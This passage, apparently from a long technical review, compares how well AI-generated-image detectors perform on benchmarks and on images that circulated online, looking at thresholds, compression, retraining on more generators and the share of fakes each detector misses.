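Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to new generators and too little to new kinds of picture. Under their definition of generalization, a detector must work on images whose generators and visual domains were both absent from its training data. Separating the two effects would require testing the detector on new domains with familiar generators, and on familiar domains with new generators.

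Their own tests only partly do this. They retrained several detectors on 60,000 images, with fakes from two versions of Stable Diffusion, and tested them on three existing benchmarks. Each pair of figures below gives specificity, then recall.

| Detector | GenImage | ImagiNet | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP | 97% / 89% | 95% / 61% | 99.8% / 6% |
| AIDE | 99% / 78% | 98% / 40% | 99.9% / 6% |
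| Frozen CLIP features | 93% / 54% | 90% / 59% | 76% / 53% |
| FusionDetect | 97% / 68% | 92% / 72% | 94% / 51% |

Amanzadi and colleagues designed FusionDetect, a detector that combines features from frozen copies of CLIP and DINOv2. They trained only a small classifier on top of those features.

The generators and later processing are more likely than unfamiliar subject matter to be the main reasons SSP and AIDE missed 94% of the fakes in Chameleon. The training set already included images made from prompts based on Chameleon's pictures, as well as samples from the other two benchmarks. This test can't separate the effects of the generators from those of later processing. Chameleon's fakes come from art-sharing websites, and its creators did not report which generators made them.

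Amanzadi and colleagues also built OmniGen, a test set with 12 newer generators and a wide range of subjects. It changes both the generator and the content, so either could cause a detector to fail. FusionDetect did better on OmniGen than on the older benchmarks, with 99% specificity and 96% recall.

REALIS gives a cleaner comparison because its generators used a common pool of prompts. Kandinsky 5 was hard to detect in every content category and SD 3.5 Large-Turbo was easy to detect in all of them, consistent with the earlier finding that AUC varied far more between generators than between types of content. That finding covers seven open-source generators and broad categories such as portraits and night scenes, and the researchers had deliberately removed most differences in content between real and fake images. Content can matter far more when the training data associate it with one class,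 as in the cats-and-dogs experiment.

### How an average AUC hides a moving threshold

Many studies measure AUC on one dataset at a time and report the average, which can hide false alarms on real images. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores every fake in a dataset 0.9 and every real image 0.8. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every real image.

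On a second hypothetical dataset, the same detector scores every fake 0.2 and every real image 0.1. The AUC is again 1, but this time the detector misses every fake. Each dataset has a threshold that separates its images perfectly, but a user with a mixture of the two has to choose one threshold for both. On an equal mixture, the AUC falls to 0.75 because the fakes from the second dataset score below the real images from the first, and no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 75%.

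Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, propose a measure called Cross-AUC to account for this. It combines the average of the separate AUCs with the Wasserstein distance between the scores of real and fake images, which is how far, on average, one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In the example, that distance is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small shift could move both groups across the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure on seven datasets, most of them collections of manipulated faces, but the problem is the same for wholly generated images. A large distance makes a fixed threshold safer but does not guarantee that it is in the right place. The distance also does not show whether the errors will be misses or false alarms.

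A method in *TwinD* (2026), a paper on face manipulation, helps to locate the shift. It compares a new dataset with a reference one and divides the change in AUC into a part due to the real images and a part due to the fakes. The part due to real images is

½ [AUC(new real, old fake) − AUC(old real, old fake)] + ½ [AUC(new real, new fake) − AUC(old real, new fake)]

The part due to fakes is calculated the same way, with the roles of real and fake images swapped, and the two parts add up to the total change. In the example, the AUC stays the same from the low-scoring dataset to the high-scoring one, but the real images contribute −0.5 and the fakes +0.5, which reveals the shift in scores. If only the generator has changed, the part due to real images should be zero.

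REALIS includes an example of a detector with a high AUC but a badly placed threshold. On images from one variant of FLUX.1-dev, the retrained detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of the fakes. DMID flags under 1% of real images, so there was room to lower its threshold. LASTED, which had a recall of 12%, flags fewer than 0.05% of real images.

Scores can also shift with a picture's style. Gushchin and colleagues sorted the open-source part of Expert into five groups by an automatic rating of visual appeal. From the least to the most appealing group, false alarms rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and misses fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. AUC, with each generator weighted equally, hardly changed. More appealing pictures, whether real or fake, got higher scores, so at a fixed threshold more of the real ones were flagged and fewer of the fakes were missed.

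### Compression, resizing and cropping

Li and colleagues repeated their tests after compressing the images as JPEGs at quality 50, which is fairly strong compression. The table gives averages over all 25 collections. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 50%.

| Detector | Specificity before → after | Recall before → after | Average precision before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
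| SAFE | 96.8% → 100% | 63.0% → 0.0% | 82.6% → 48.7% |
| AIDE | 88.1% → 98.9% | 67.0% → 1.5% | 82.7% → 50.3% |
| FreqNet | 65.9% → 99.5% | 66.4% → 1.4% | 70.1% → 53.0% |
| Frozen CLIP features | 73.3% → 91.1% | 71.5% → 33.0% | 75.6% → 71.6% |
| CNNSpot | 98.2% → 94.3% | 11.6% → 17.2% | 67.0% → 63.7% |

SAFE, the most accurate detector on untouched images, labelled every compressed image real. It therefore missed every generated image, but its specificity rose to 100%, so a test using only real photographs would have shown an improvement. FreqNet also labelled almost every compressed image real, although it had flagged a third of the untouched real images as fake.

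Average precision indicates how much of the performance lost to compression a new threshold could recover. SAFE and AIDE could no longer rank fakes above real images. The detector built on frozen CLIP features lost more than half its recall but still ranked images almost as well as before, so compression had mainly shifted its scores towards "real". Unlike the others, CNNSpot produced slightly more false alarms and fewer misses after compression.

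The way an image is fitted to a detector's input size also affects the balance of errors. Li and colleagues compared shrinking the whole image with cropping a piece at full resolution. Cropping raised specificity for all six detectors they tested, from 63% to 97% for SAFE, but it raised recall for only one, by about one percentage point. They suggest that cropping preserves the fine detail typical of real photographs, while fakes vary too much to benefit consistently. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. An investigator who shrinks images before running SAFE would wrongly flag about 12 times as many real photographs as one who crops them.

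Gushchin and colleagues found a less one-sided effect. After random chains of one to five transformations, conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and also flagged more real photographs. Vision-language models, which the researchers simply asked to judge the pictures, flagged more real photographs but missed fewer fakes after every type of processing.

The difference between the two benchmarks may come from how the detectors were trained. The retrained REALIS detectors were trained on compressed, blurred and noisy images of both classes, which makes it harder for them to associate compression with real photographs. FusionDetect was also trained on some compressed and blurred images, and at JPEG quality 50 its accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.5%, while SSP's fell from 77% to 51%.

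A detector's performance on unprocessed images does not fully predict its performance on processed ones. On Expert, DMID had the highest AUC of the retrained detectors when the images were unprocessed. After processing, its AUC was about 0.63, while the detector built on frozen CLIP features had an AUC of about 0.76.

### Detectors and generators that break the pattern

The false-positive rate in REALIS averaged 16%, but the detectors fell into two very different groups. DMID, AIDE and LASTED flagged under 1% of real images, while MaskSim flagged 41% to 43% and Effort 52% to 59%, depending on the image set. All of them had trained on the same collection, so the tendency to label images "real" depends on a detector's design and training as well as on the limited set of generators that made its training fakes.

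These two detectors flagged more images but were no better at telling fake images from real ones. On the open-source part of Expert, MaskSim had an AUC of 0.58 and Effort 0.67, well below several detectors that rarely raise false alarms. Effort still ranked second in the researchers' comparison by F1, a measure that combines recall and precision but gives no credit for correctly accepting real images. A buyer who compared detectors by F1 could therefore choose one that flags most genuine photographs.

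Specificity can also vary with the real images used. In AIGIBench, FreqNet correctly classified 99% of the real images in the ProGAN collection but only 25% of those in the Midjourney collection, a difference that only the real images can explain. Its average of 66% is far from both figures.

Some unseen generators are easy to detect. Playground v2.5 was absent from the REALIS training data, yet detectors distinguished its images from real ones better than they did those from several generators they had trained on. The most impressive images are also not always the hardest to detect. HiDream-I1 ranked first among the open-source generators on three automated measures of human preference, but detectors handled it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. Kandinsky 5, the hardest to detect of the seven open-source generators in Expert, ranked only fourth on those measures.

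Which generators' images are hard to detect varies by detector. FreqNet did poorly on many REALIS generators but had the highest AUC of the plotted detectors on Kandinsky 5. In the study by Ren and colleagues, released detectors averaged 19% accuracy on Imagen 4. FusionDetect, however, detected 95% of the Imagen 4 images in OmniGen, though it was trained on nothing newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

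That second result may overstate how well FusionDetect works. The fakes in OmniGen are all 1,024 pixels square and come from a single prompt template for richly detailed, photorealistic scenes, whereas the real images come from the photography website Unsplash. The real and fake images could therefore differ in style and size as well as origin. Chameleon also takes its real images from Unsplash, but its fakes are images that people had posted online. On that benchmark, Amanzadi and colleagues measured a recall of only 51%.

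### What benchmarks cannot show about use

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) begin *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* by observing that detectors with good benchmark scores routinely fail in practice. One reason is that careful benchmarks leave out awkward images. To prevent shortcuts, Gushchin and colleagues discarded collages, multi-panel layouts and images dominated by text, which are common among the memes and screenshots that moderators check. Their fakes are also generated entirely by text-to-image models, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors catch a real photograph with one altered object.

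Benchmarks also select fakes differently from people who publish them. A benchmark takes a generator's output more or less at random, or filters it with automatic quality scores. Someone trying to deceive may generate dozens of pictures, then crop and publish the most convincing one. Recall on the fakes that reach an investigator could be lower than the benchmark figure, or higher if most people use older generators. Only tests on pictures that have circulated, such as WildAIGC-Bench, can show which is the case.

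Artificial processing also only roughly approximates what platforms do to uploads. Some processing chains in REALIS include heavy noise or deliberate attacks on image-recognition networks, which ordinary shared photographs never undergo. Others may alter an image less than real screenshots and repeated uploads do.

Most of these benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of real and fake images, and the detectors in them are research models with known training data. A newsroom might check 50 genuine pictures for every fake, so accuracy and precision from a balanced benchmark would not apply to it. It might also use a commercial service that the provider retrains without notice. Unless the provider discloses its training data, the newsroom cannot know which generators the detector was not trained on.

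## Experiments in raising recall without raising false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold raises recall without adding many false alarms only if the detector still scores fakes from new generators higher than most real images. Researchers have also tried training on more generators, which can improve this ranking, and having a person review doubtful images.

### Refitting the threshold on a sample of new images

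Yang and colleagues, whose theory explains why zero stops being the best threshold, also tested a correction. They used 100 random images from each generator's test set to choose a new threshold. Choosing the threshold took under a millisecond.

They chose the threshold in two ways. When they knew which of the 100 images were fake, they smoothed the logits of the real images into one curve and those of the fakes into another, then picked the threshold with the lowest total error. When they did not know, they used the balance point of all 100 logits, which in the method's basic form is their average. The table shows average accuracy on GenImage's eight generators for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

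| Detector | Default threshold | Fitted with labels | Fitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 81.8% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Effort | 91.4% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| AIDE | 88.2% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Frozen CLIP features | 77.1% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| CNNSpot | 69.4% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

Yang and colleagues report only this combined accuracy, not recall and specificity separately, but in the best cases it is enough to estimate roughly how each changed. One such case is RINE's jump from 53.2% to 97.3% on GLIDE's images, mentioned earlier. Because the test set has equal numbers of real and fake images, recall and specificity added up to 106.5% before the change and 194.7% after it, so neither can have been below 94.7% afterward. If RINE accepted nearly all real images before the change, it caught only about 7% of the fakes. In that case, recall rose by almost 90 percentage points, and specificity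 fell by about five at most.

Lower accuracy figures are compatible with different combinations of recall and false alarms. CNNSpot's accuracy on the same images rose from 50% to 65%, which could mean 30% recall with no false alarms, or 65% recall with 35% of real photographs flagged as fake.

The version without labels can also make a detector less accurate. It lowered CNNSpot's accuracy from 50% to 38% on images from BigGAN, an older GAN, after which the detector flagged a larger share of the real images than of the fakes. This version also depends on the proportion of fakes. In the earlier example, real images had an average logit of −4 and new fakes −1. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is −2.5, which is the best threshold. If only 2% of the images are fake, the average drops to −3.94, and a threshold there would flag 49% of the real images.

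An investigator with one picture from an unknown source can't use either version, because there is no sample to fit. The method suits someone who has many images from the same source, such as a moderator handling a large campaign. It could also help someone who suspects a particular generator and can make images with it, although the real images in the sample would still need to resemble those under investigation. In the experiments, as few as ten images gave good results, but those ten came from the test set.

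In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested five audio deepfake detectors on recordings from social media and measured how much accuracy depends on using the test data to set the threshold. On one collection of celebrity voices, the best detector had an F1 score of 91% with a threshold calculated from the test recordings, 78% with one taken from another dataset and 65% with the usual threshold of 50%. They also compared thresholds for three of the detectors on whole recordings from a newer collection, mostly from Instagram. At the 50% threshold, all three classified every recording as genuine, including the fakes.

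### Setting the threshold from real images alone

A user can set a threshold from real images alone, before seeing any images from the new generator. Such a threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a study of generated chest X-rays, describes a threshold set from 3,000 genuine X-rays to limit false alarms to 5%. If a new genuine X-ray comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 3,001 places in the combined ranking. If the detector flags only scores in the top 150 places, the new X-ray has just under a 5% chance of being flagged.

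The guarantee holds for any detector, however inaccurate, but it fails if the new genuine images differ from the reference images. It also doesn't limit how many fakes the detector misses.

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* tests such thresholds on a much wider range of images, with a detector called SaySee. SaySee uses a vision-language model, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. Subtracting the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" gives a direction in that space. The full method averages many such pairs of descriptions, covering photographs, paintings, screenshots and other types of image. The score is

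s(x) = ⟨z(x), w⟩ − b(x)

z(x) is the list of numbers for the image, w is the direction, and the first term measures how far the image lies along w. The correction b(x) allows for file format, image type and content, all of which can raise the score of a genuine image. The researchers estimated the correction from real images only and did not train SaySee on labelled fakes, although the underlying model's original training data probably included many generated images.

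SaySee first used a fixed threshold, chosen using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and later switched to the real-image thresholds described earlier, which aim for about 5% false alarms. The table gives recall, then the false-positive rate, for the main version of SaySee on 24 test collections.

| Images used to set the threshold | Standard benchmarks | Images from the web | Latest generators | All 24 collections |
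|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated | 96.9% / 0.2% | 93.8% / 2.5% | 76.5% / 1.5% | 88.9% / 1.5% |
| Varied real images | 98.6% / 1.2% | 97.2% / 18.6% | 86.2% / 7.9% | 93.9% / 9.9% |
| Varied real images, with social media photographs added | 97.7% / 0.5% | 95.5% / 7.6% | 81.0% / 3.4% | 91.3% / 4.1% |

The fixed threshold already did well, and the others improved on it only modestly. With social media photographs in the reference set, SaySee caught another 2.4% of fakes and flagged another 2.6% of real images. When the reference set left out those photographs, it flagged 18.6% of the real images from the web, nearly four times the intended rate. Anyone using this method needs reference photographs that have passed through the same platforms and apps as the pictures being checked.

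Setting a threshold from real images controls false alarms, but it raises recall only if the previous threshold was stricter than necessary. In a second version of SaySee, built on a different model, the original threshold flagged 8.1% of real images. The new thresholds were higher, so false alarms fell to 4.1–7.6%, and recall fell from 90.6% to 84.4–90.2%.

Even the main version of SaySee failed on MLLMGenSet, a collection of images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. It caught only 17.8% of the fakes at the fixed threshold and at most 39.0% at other thresholds. Most of the images are text layouts, and the collection's creators had processed and enlarged half of the images. SaySee missed 92% of the processed fakes and 72% of the original files. On another collection, it missed no more than 4% of the images from GPT Image 2, so text and processing account for more of the failure than the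 generator does. Its AUC on the original files alone was 0.95, which suggests that a lower threshold could catch many of the fakes it missed there.

Much of SaySee's performance comes from its underlying model. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on that model's features, using about 320,000 labelled images, and it reached an average AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.982 for SaySee. Users can set a threshold from real images with any tool that returns a score, not just SaySee, provided they can run a few hundred verified photographs through it and the provider does not change the model afterwards.

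### Training on more generators

When the scores of real and fake images overlap, a better threshold cannot help, but more varied training data might. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators and paired most of the generators' output with real photographs for training. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nearly all of these were latent diffusion models, many adapted from Stable Diffusion. The other 40 generators included GANs and commercial products.

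Park and Owens tested their detectors on 21 generators left out of the training data, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Imagen 3. The best one reached 89.2% accuracy. A detector trained on GenImage's eight generators reached 82%, and the older detector built on frozen CLIP features reached 54%. Park and Owens do not report misses and false alarms separately, so the gain in recall is unknown.

To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers held the number of training images at 100,000 and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333. Performance rose steadily but began to level off beyond about 1,000 generators. It improved even on images from GANs, although all the training generators in this experiment were latent diffusion models. Variety in design also mattered, since 19 hand-picked generators with different designs were about as useful for detecting images from commercial products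 as the thousands of similar ones. Combining the two sets worked better than using either alone.

Park and Owens suggest that varied training data also puts the default threshold in a better place. Detectors trained on 1,000 generators beat those trained on 10 popular ones by more in accuracy than in average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. Park and Owens still consider the error rates too high for many critical applications and advise against using their data to train detectors for direct real-world use.

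The 21 test generators were new to the detectors but came from roughly the same period as the training data. A deployed detector has to detect images from generators released later. *AIGI-26* (2026) similarly notes that benchmarks can cover many generators and still leave out the latest.

In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) arranged 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date, in nine groups of four. At each step they trained a detector on every group so far and tested it on the next. The best detector by AUC, a fully retrained DINOv2 network, averaged an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 84% on the next group.

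The average hides a sharp drop in performance when Stable Diffusion appeared. The training data then ran up to June 2022 and the test generators dated from August 2022 to April 2023, so a detector could go out of date within months. Performance dropped less on an earlier group that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. Pellegrini and colleagues report no comparable drop for the last group, which includes DALL-E 3 and FLUX, after Stable Diffusion was added to the training data. Retraining seems to prepare a detector better for successors of known generators than for a new type of generator.

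Regular retraining requires enough images from each new generator soon after its release, along with comparable real photographs. Collecting these is harder than finding the computing power, since the largest detector took 26 hours to go through all nine steps on a single consumer graphics card.

More recent results show how performance declines without retraining. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* groups 67 generators by release date and compares SaySee with SimplicityPrevails, a classifier built on features from the vision network DINOv3. SimplicityPrevails was trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator. The SaySee figures are for its second version, whose underlying model came out in April 2025.

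| Release date of generator | Average AUC, SimplicityPrevails | Average AUC, SaySee |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2026 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

SaySee also got worse on generators released after its underlying model, but much more slowly. The 2026 figures cover only five generators. They also measure only ranking, so recall at a fixed threshold could have fallen further.

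Broad training data does not prevent this decline. In the same study, GAPL, a detector trained partly on images from Community Forensics, had a balanced accuracy of 94.3% on standard benchmarks and 70.5% on collections from the latest generators. Some of that difference has other causes. The standard benchmarks include images from some of the generators GAPL was trained on, and GAPL is sensitive to file formats. Swapping the formats of the real and fake images changed its average AUC by 26 points.

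*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives a more even comparison of five detectors, all trained on the same data and tested on 33 generators. Its averages imply that DINO-MAC had an AUC of about 0.96 on the 19 older generators and 0.86 on the 14 released after December 2024. The paper's own detector, FOX, fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, while SPAI stayed at about 0.82. The size of the drop therefore depends on the detector, and may be smaller for one that starts with a lower AUC.

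These AUC figures don't show which kind of error increased. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked both missed fakes and false alarms on images from Community Notes, X's user-written fact-checks. Between 2023 and 2025, recall fell for all the systems tested, while false-positive rates stayed fairly stable.

A more direct approach is to train on images like those in circulation. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) trained standard vision networks on 60% of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of 1,950 real and fake images from social media, and tested them on the rest. The best networks reached 81% accuracy, while calling every image fake would have scored 61%. An earlier attempt at a similar approach reached 63%, and the best commercial detector tested on the collection reached 82%.

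Much of the improvement came from careful training. For one network, changing only the size and schedule of the training steps raised accuracy on the validation images from 61% to 85%. Earlier low scores for open-source detectors may therefore partly reflect poor tuning. But the training and test images came from the same collection and year, so the experiment shows how well a detector can do when its training data matches the test images. It doesn't show how the detector would handle later generators.

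The best network could catch just over 30% of the fakes without flagging any real images. That might be useful to a platform that wants to remove some fakes automatically, but it misses nearly 70% even with closely matched training data. The test set had only about 300 real images, so a network with a true false-positive rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Castaneda and colleagues also identified this threshold from the test results, which makes the network look better than it would with a threshold fixed beforehand.

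All three training studies found that retraining the whole network worked better than freezing it and training a small layer on top. This appears to contradict Ojha and colleagues, who recommended freezing CLIP so that training could not narrow its features. The training data may explain the difference. A network trained on fakes from one generator can learn to detect them by a single trace, but it has to keep more of its features when the fakes come from many sources.

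### Letting the detector answer "unknown"

A detector can also leave uncertain images for a person to judge. This is usually done with two thresholds, for example by calling an image real if it scores below 0.1, fake if it scores above 0.9 and unknown in between. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of general image classifiers, describes the trade-off between a classifier's errors and the share of images it leaves undecided. It also notes that measures of uncertainty can become much less reliable when the images change, as they do with a new generator.

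The table shows what this could mean for unseen fakes by applying thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 to the bell curves from the earlier worked example.

| Images | Called real | Sent for review | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81.6% | 18.3% | 0.1% |
| Familiar fakes | 0.1% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| New fakes | 27.5% | 67.0% | 5.5% |
| New fakes that score like real images | 81.6% | 18.3% | 0.1% |

Suppose a newsroom checks 980 real images and 20 new fakes. With a single threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag about 6 of the fakes and 22 of the real images. With the two thresholds, it would send about 13 of the fakes and 179 real images to a reviewer. It would still confidently accept 5 or 6 fakes. If the new fakes score like real images, only about 4 of the 20 would reach the reviewer. These figures are calculated from invented scores rather than measured, but they show that the benefit of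 using two thresholds depends on new fakes getting middling scores.

A detector could instead warn that an image is unlike anything in its training data. In the plot by Ojha and colleagues, however, diffusion fakes lay among the real photographs, so a warning based on distance in those features would rarely have flagged them. It might also flag genuine pictures from an unfamiliar phone or in an unusual style. Features from a different network could work better if they separate the new fakes from real photographs.

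*Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that few deepfake studies have examined whether detectors are more uncertain about the images they misclassify. High uncertainty scores don't guarantee this, since a detector might assign them to blurry photographs and give low scores to convincing fakes.

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a review team needs, the share of a system's errors that falls among the fixed number of cases the team can handle. The paper applies this measure to a general classifier, not a trained deepfake detector. It cites a study by Collins, Li and Nguyen of video detectors on 22 datasets, which tried choosing a suitable detector for each video. The apparent gains vanished when the researchers held whole families of data out of training. A review system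 could fail in the same way, so tests should use generators that played no part in training the detector or setting its review thresholds.

The software around a detector can also turn "unknown" into a false verdict. *Fusion Under Component Failure* reports that when a detector can't process a file, the software commonly catches the error and returns a score of 0, which the rest of the system treats as a confident "real". The paper's own system, which combined five detectors, made the opposite mistake. When four gave no score and the fifth classified the image as real, it put the probability of AI generation at 99.85%, and when all five gave no score, at 99.95%. Neither probability is evidence about the image, so a missing score needs its own label in the review queue.

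## Tests on images that circulated online

Researchers who generate their own test images know which model made each one and control what happens to the files. They often can't identify the generator of a picture collected from the web, so they can't tell whether a detector was trained on that generator's output. Platforms have usually compressed and resized these pictures, and users may have cropped them or taken screenshots. Many of the fakes are genuine photographs with one altered detail. Researchers also depend on someone having exposed the fake, for instance by finding the original photograph or getting the creator to admit to using AI.

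Tests on images that circulated online give a better estimate of how often a detector fails on the images that investigators and moderators receive, but they make it harder to tell why it fails.

### Fakes exposed by reporters and fact-checkers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *WildAIGC-Bench* by following news events and false claims instead of particular generators. Automated searches gathered candidate images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts. Human reviewers checked that the evidence of AI use concerned the image itself, since a genuine photograph with a false caption is not a fake. They accepted as evidence admissions by creators, AI watermarks, comparisons with original photographs and published investigations. The researchers did not use detectors to choose images. The benchmark has 600 fakes and 638 genuine photographs of similar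 subjects, most often public affairs and conflict.

The researchers tested 24 systems of three kinds. Ten were visual detectors, trained classifiers like those in earlier sections, with a threshold of 0.5. Six were forensic specialists, multimodal models (language models that also accept pictures) with extra training in detecting fakes. The other eight were general-purpose multimodal models, such as Gemini and GPT, which the researchers asked for a verdict and a short reason.

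| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual detectors, average of 10** | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% |
| **Forensic specialists, average of 6** | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| **General-purpose models, average of 8** | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
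| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |

Every system missed at least a third of the fakes. FakeVLM missed the fewest, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs.

PE-518 shows that a detector with high benchmark scores can still miss most of the fakes in the new collection. Yu and colleagues built it themselves from a large pretrained vision network and trained it partly on images from social media. On eight other benchmarks, it averaged 95% balanced accuracy, with 93% recall and 2.7% false positives. One of those benchmarks, WildRF, had also supplied some of PE-518's training images, but the average without WildRF is still 94%. On the new collection, PE-518's recall fell by 70 percentage points, while its false-positive rate improved slightly.

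A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. Each of the ten visual detectors had an AUC between 0.07 and 0.45 below its average on the other benchmarks. PE-518's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.57. Its recall, false-positive rate and AUC together imply that a fake it missed scores higher than a photograph it accepted only about 45% of the time. PE-518 therefore gave high scores to a minority of the fakes, and its scores don't help find the rest. Lowering its threshold would, on the whole, add false alarms at least as fast as detections. For B-Free, the same calculation gives about 63%, so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed fakes but add many false alarms.

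Compression by social media platforms is probably not the main cause either. For *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Half were fakes from accounts that openly post AI-generated work. These files had also passed through the platforms, yet PE-518 caught 88% of the fakes and flagged 6% of the real images. The best detectors the team retrained reached an AUC of 0.98 on the collection.

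The two collections differ mainly in which fakes they contain. People who post AI art have no need to pass it off as photography, but many of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench had circulated as photographic evidence, and some are small edits to real photographs. Konstantinidou and colleagues also removed screenshots and pictures with heavy text, which makes their collection easier for detectors. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of WildAIGC-Bench to a combination of realism, local edits and quality loss from sharing, but their results don't show how much each contributes.

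### Fakes that most systems miss

Of the 600 fakes, 222 (37%) passed as real on at least 18 of the 24 systems, and eight passed on all 24. For 96 of the fakes (16%), at least three quarters of the systems of each kind were wrong.

If the ten visual detectors made mistakes independently, their individual miss rates would lead all ten to miss about 23 of the same fakes, but all ten missed 94. On the same assumption, all eight general-purpose models would have missed one or two of the same fakes, but all eight missed 89. Some pictures are evidently hard for almost any system, so when a second detector agrees that a picture is real, that is weaker evidence than its own error rate suggests.

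These pictures were made in different ways. In one, someone had added luxury-brand clothing to a press photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 detectors classified it as real. In another, AI had sharpened low-resolution footage and added facial details missing from the recording, and 23 detectors classified it as real. Others were entirely synthetic, such as an aerial view of a hospital supposedly wrecked by a hurricane.

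Visual detectors and general-purpose models catch some of each other's misses. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every visual detector had missed, and B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini had missed. But flagging an image whenever either system flags it also combines their false alarms. When Yu and colleagues paired each visual detector with each general-purpose model, recall rose by a median of 9.4 percentage points over the general-purpose model alone, and false positives rose by a median of 9.0. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs.

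### Edited photographs and their originals

Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited pictures. These pairs allow an unusually strict test because both versions show the same scene. A system gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original.

Gemini did best, getting 8 of the 20 pairs right, and PE-518 got none. In 17 pairs, most of the systems accepted both pictures as real. All 24 systems failed on a pair showing a storefront where parked vehicles were creating a fire hazard. According to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, someone used AI to remove two vehicles from the photograph and submitted the result as proof that the hazard was gone.

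FakeVLM got six pairs right, but it flags so many images, both real and fake, that random verdicts at the same rates would get about seven right.

The visual detectors' scores show whether a better threshold could help. If the edit scores no higher than the original, no threshold can classify both correctly. PE-518 scored the edit higher in 9 of the 20 pairs, about what chance would produce. The best three detectors each did so in 14 pairs, a result that chance would match or beat about 6% of the time. B-Free ranked 13 pairs correctly but classified both images correctly in only 4, because the same threshold has to be used for every scene. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the systems against each other, but enough to show that nearly all of them are poor at detecting small edits.

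### Why general-purpose models do better

The general-purpose models did best overall, partly because they use information that visual detectors ignore. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues compared results on the file as they found it, which usually included a caption or other surrounding material, with results on a crop of the picture alone. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 percentage points but lowered the general-purpose models' average by 13. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of these fakes before cropping and 34% afterwards.

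The size of the drop depended on what the crop removed. The general-purpose models' recall fell by 45 points on the 12 images that lost both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event. It rose by 1 point on the 35 images that lost neither. GPT labeled one picture of a train as AI-generated because of a visible watermark from the video generator Sora, then labeled the same picture as real without the watermark. The table above uses the cropped versions, so the removed clues don't affect its results.

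A model can use what it knows about the world even when an image has no caption. Kimi flagged a fake image of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation included the fact that the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT accepted the image as genuine because the light and terrain looked consistent with a real fire.

Such knowledge is legitimate evidence, but the test may overstate how much it helps with a new picture. Most of the fakes came from published reports, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered some of them before. A model is less likely to have useful information about a fake that is very recent or concerns an obscure local event. The genuine photographs also had no captions or screenshot borders, so the test can't show whether these cause false alarms.

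Cropping away the surrounding post usually helps visual detectors. It raised AIDE's recall on these images from 12% to 35%, although two of the ten detectors did slightly worse.

### Images that people suspected in 2024

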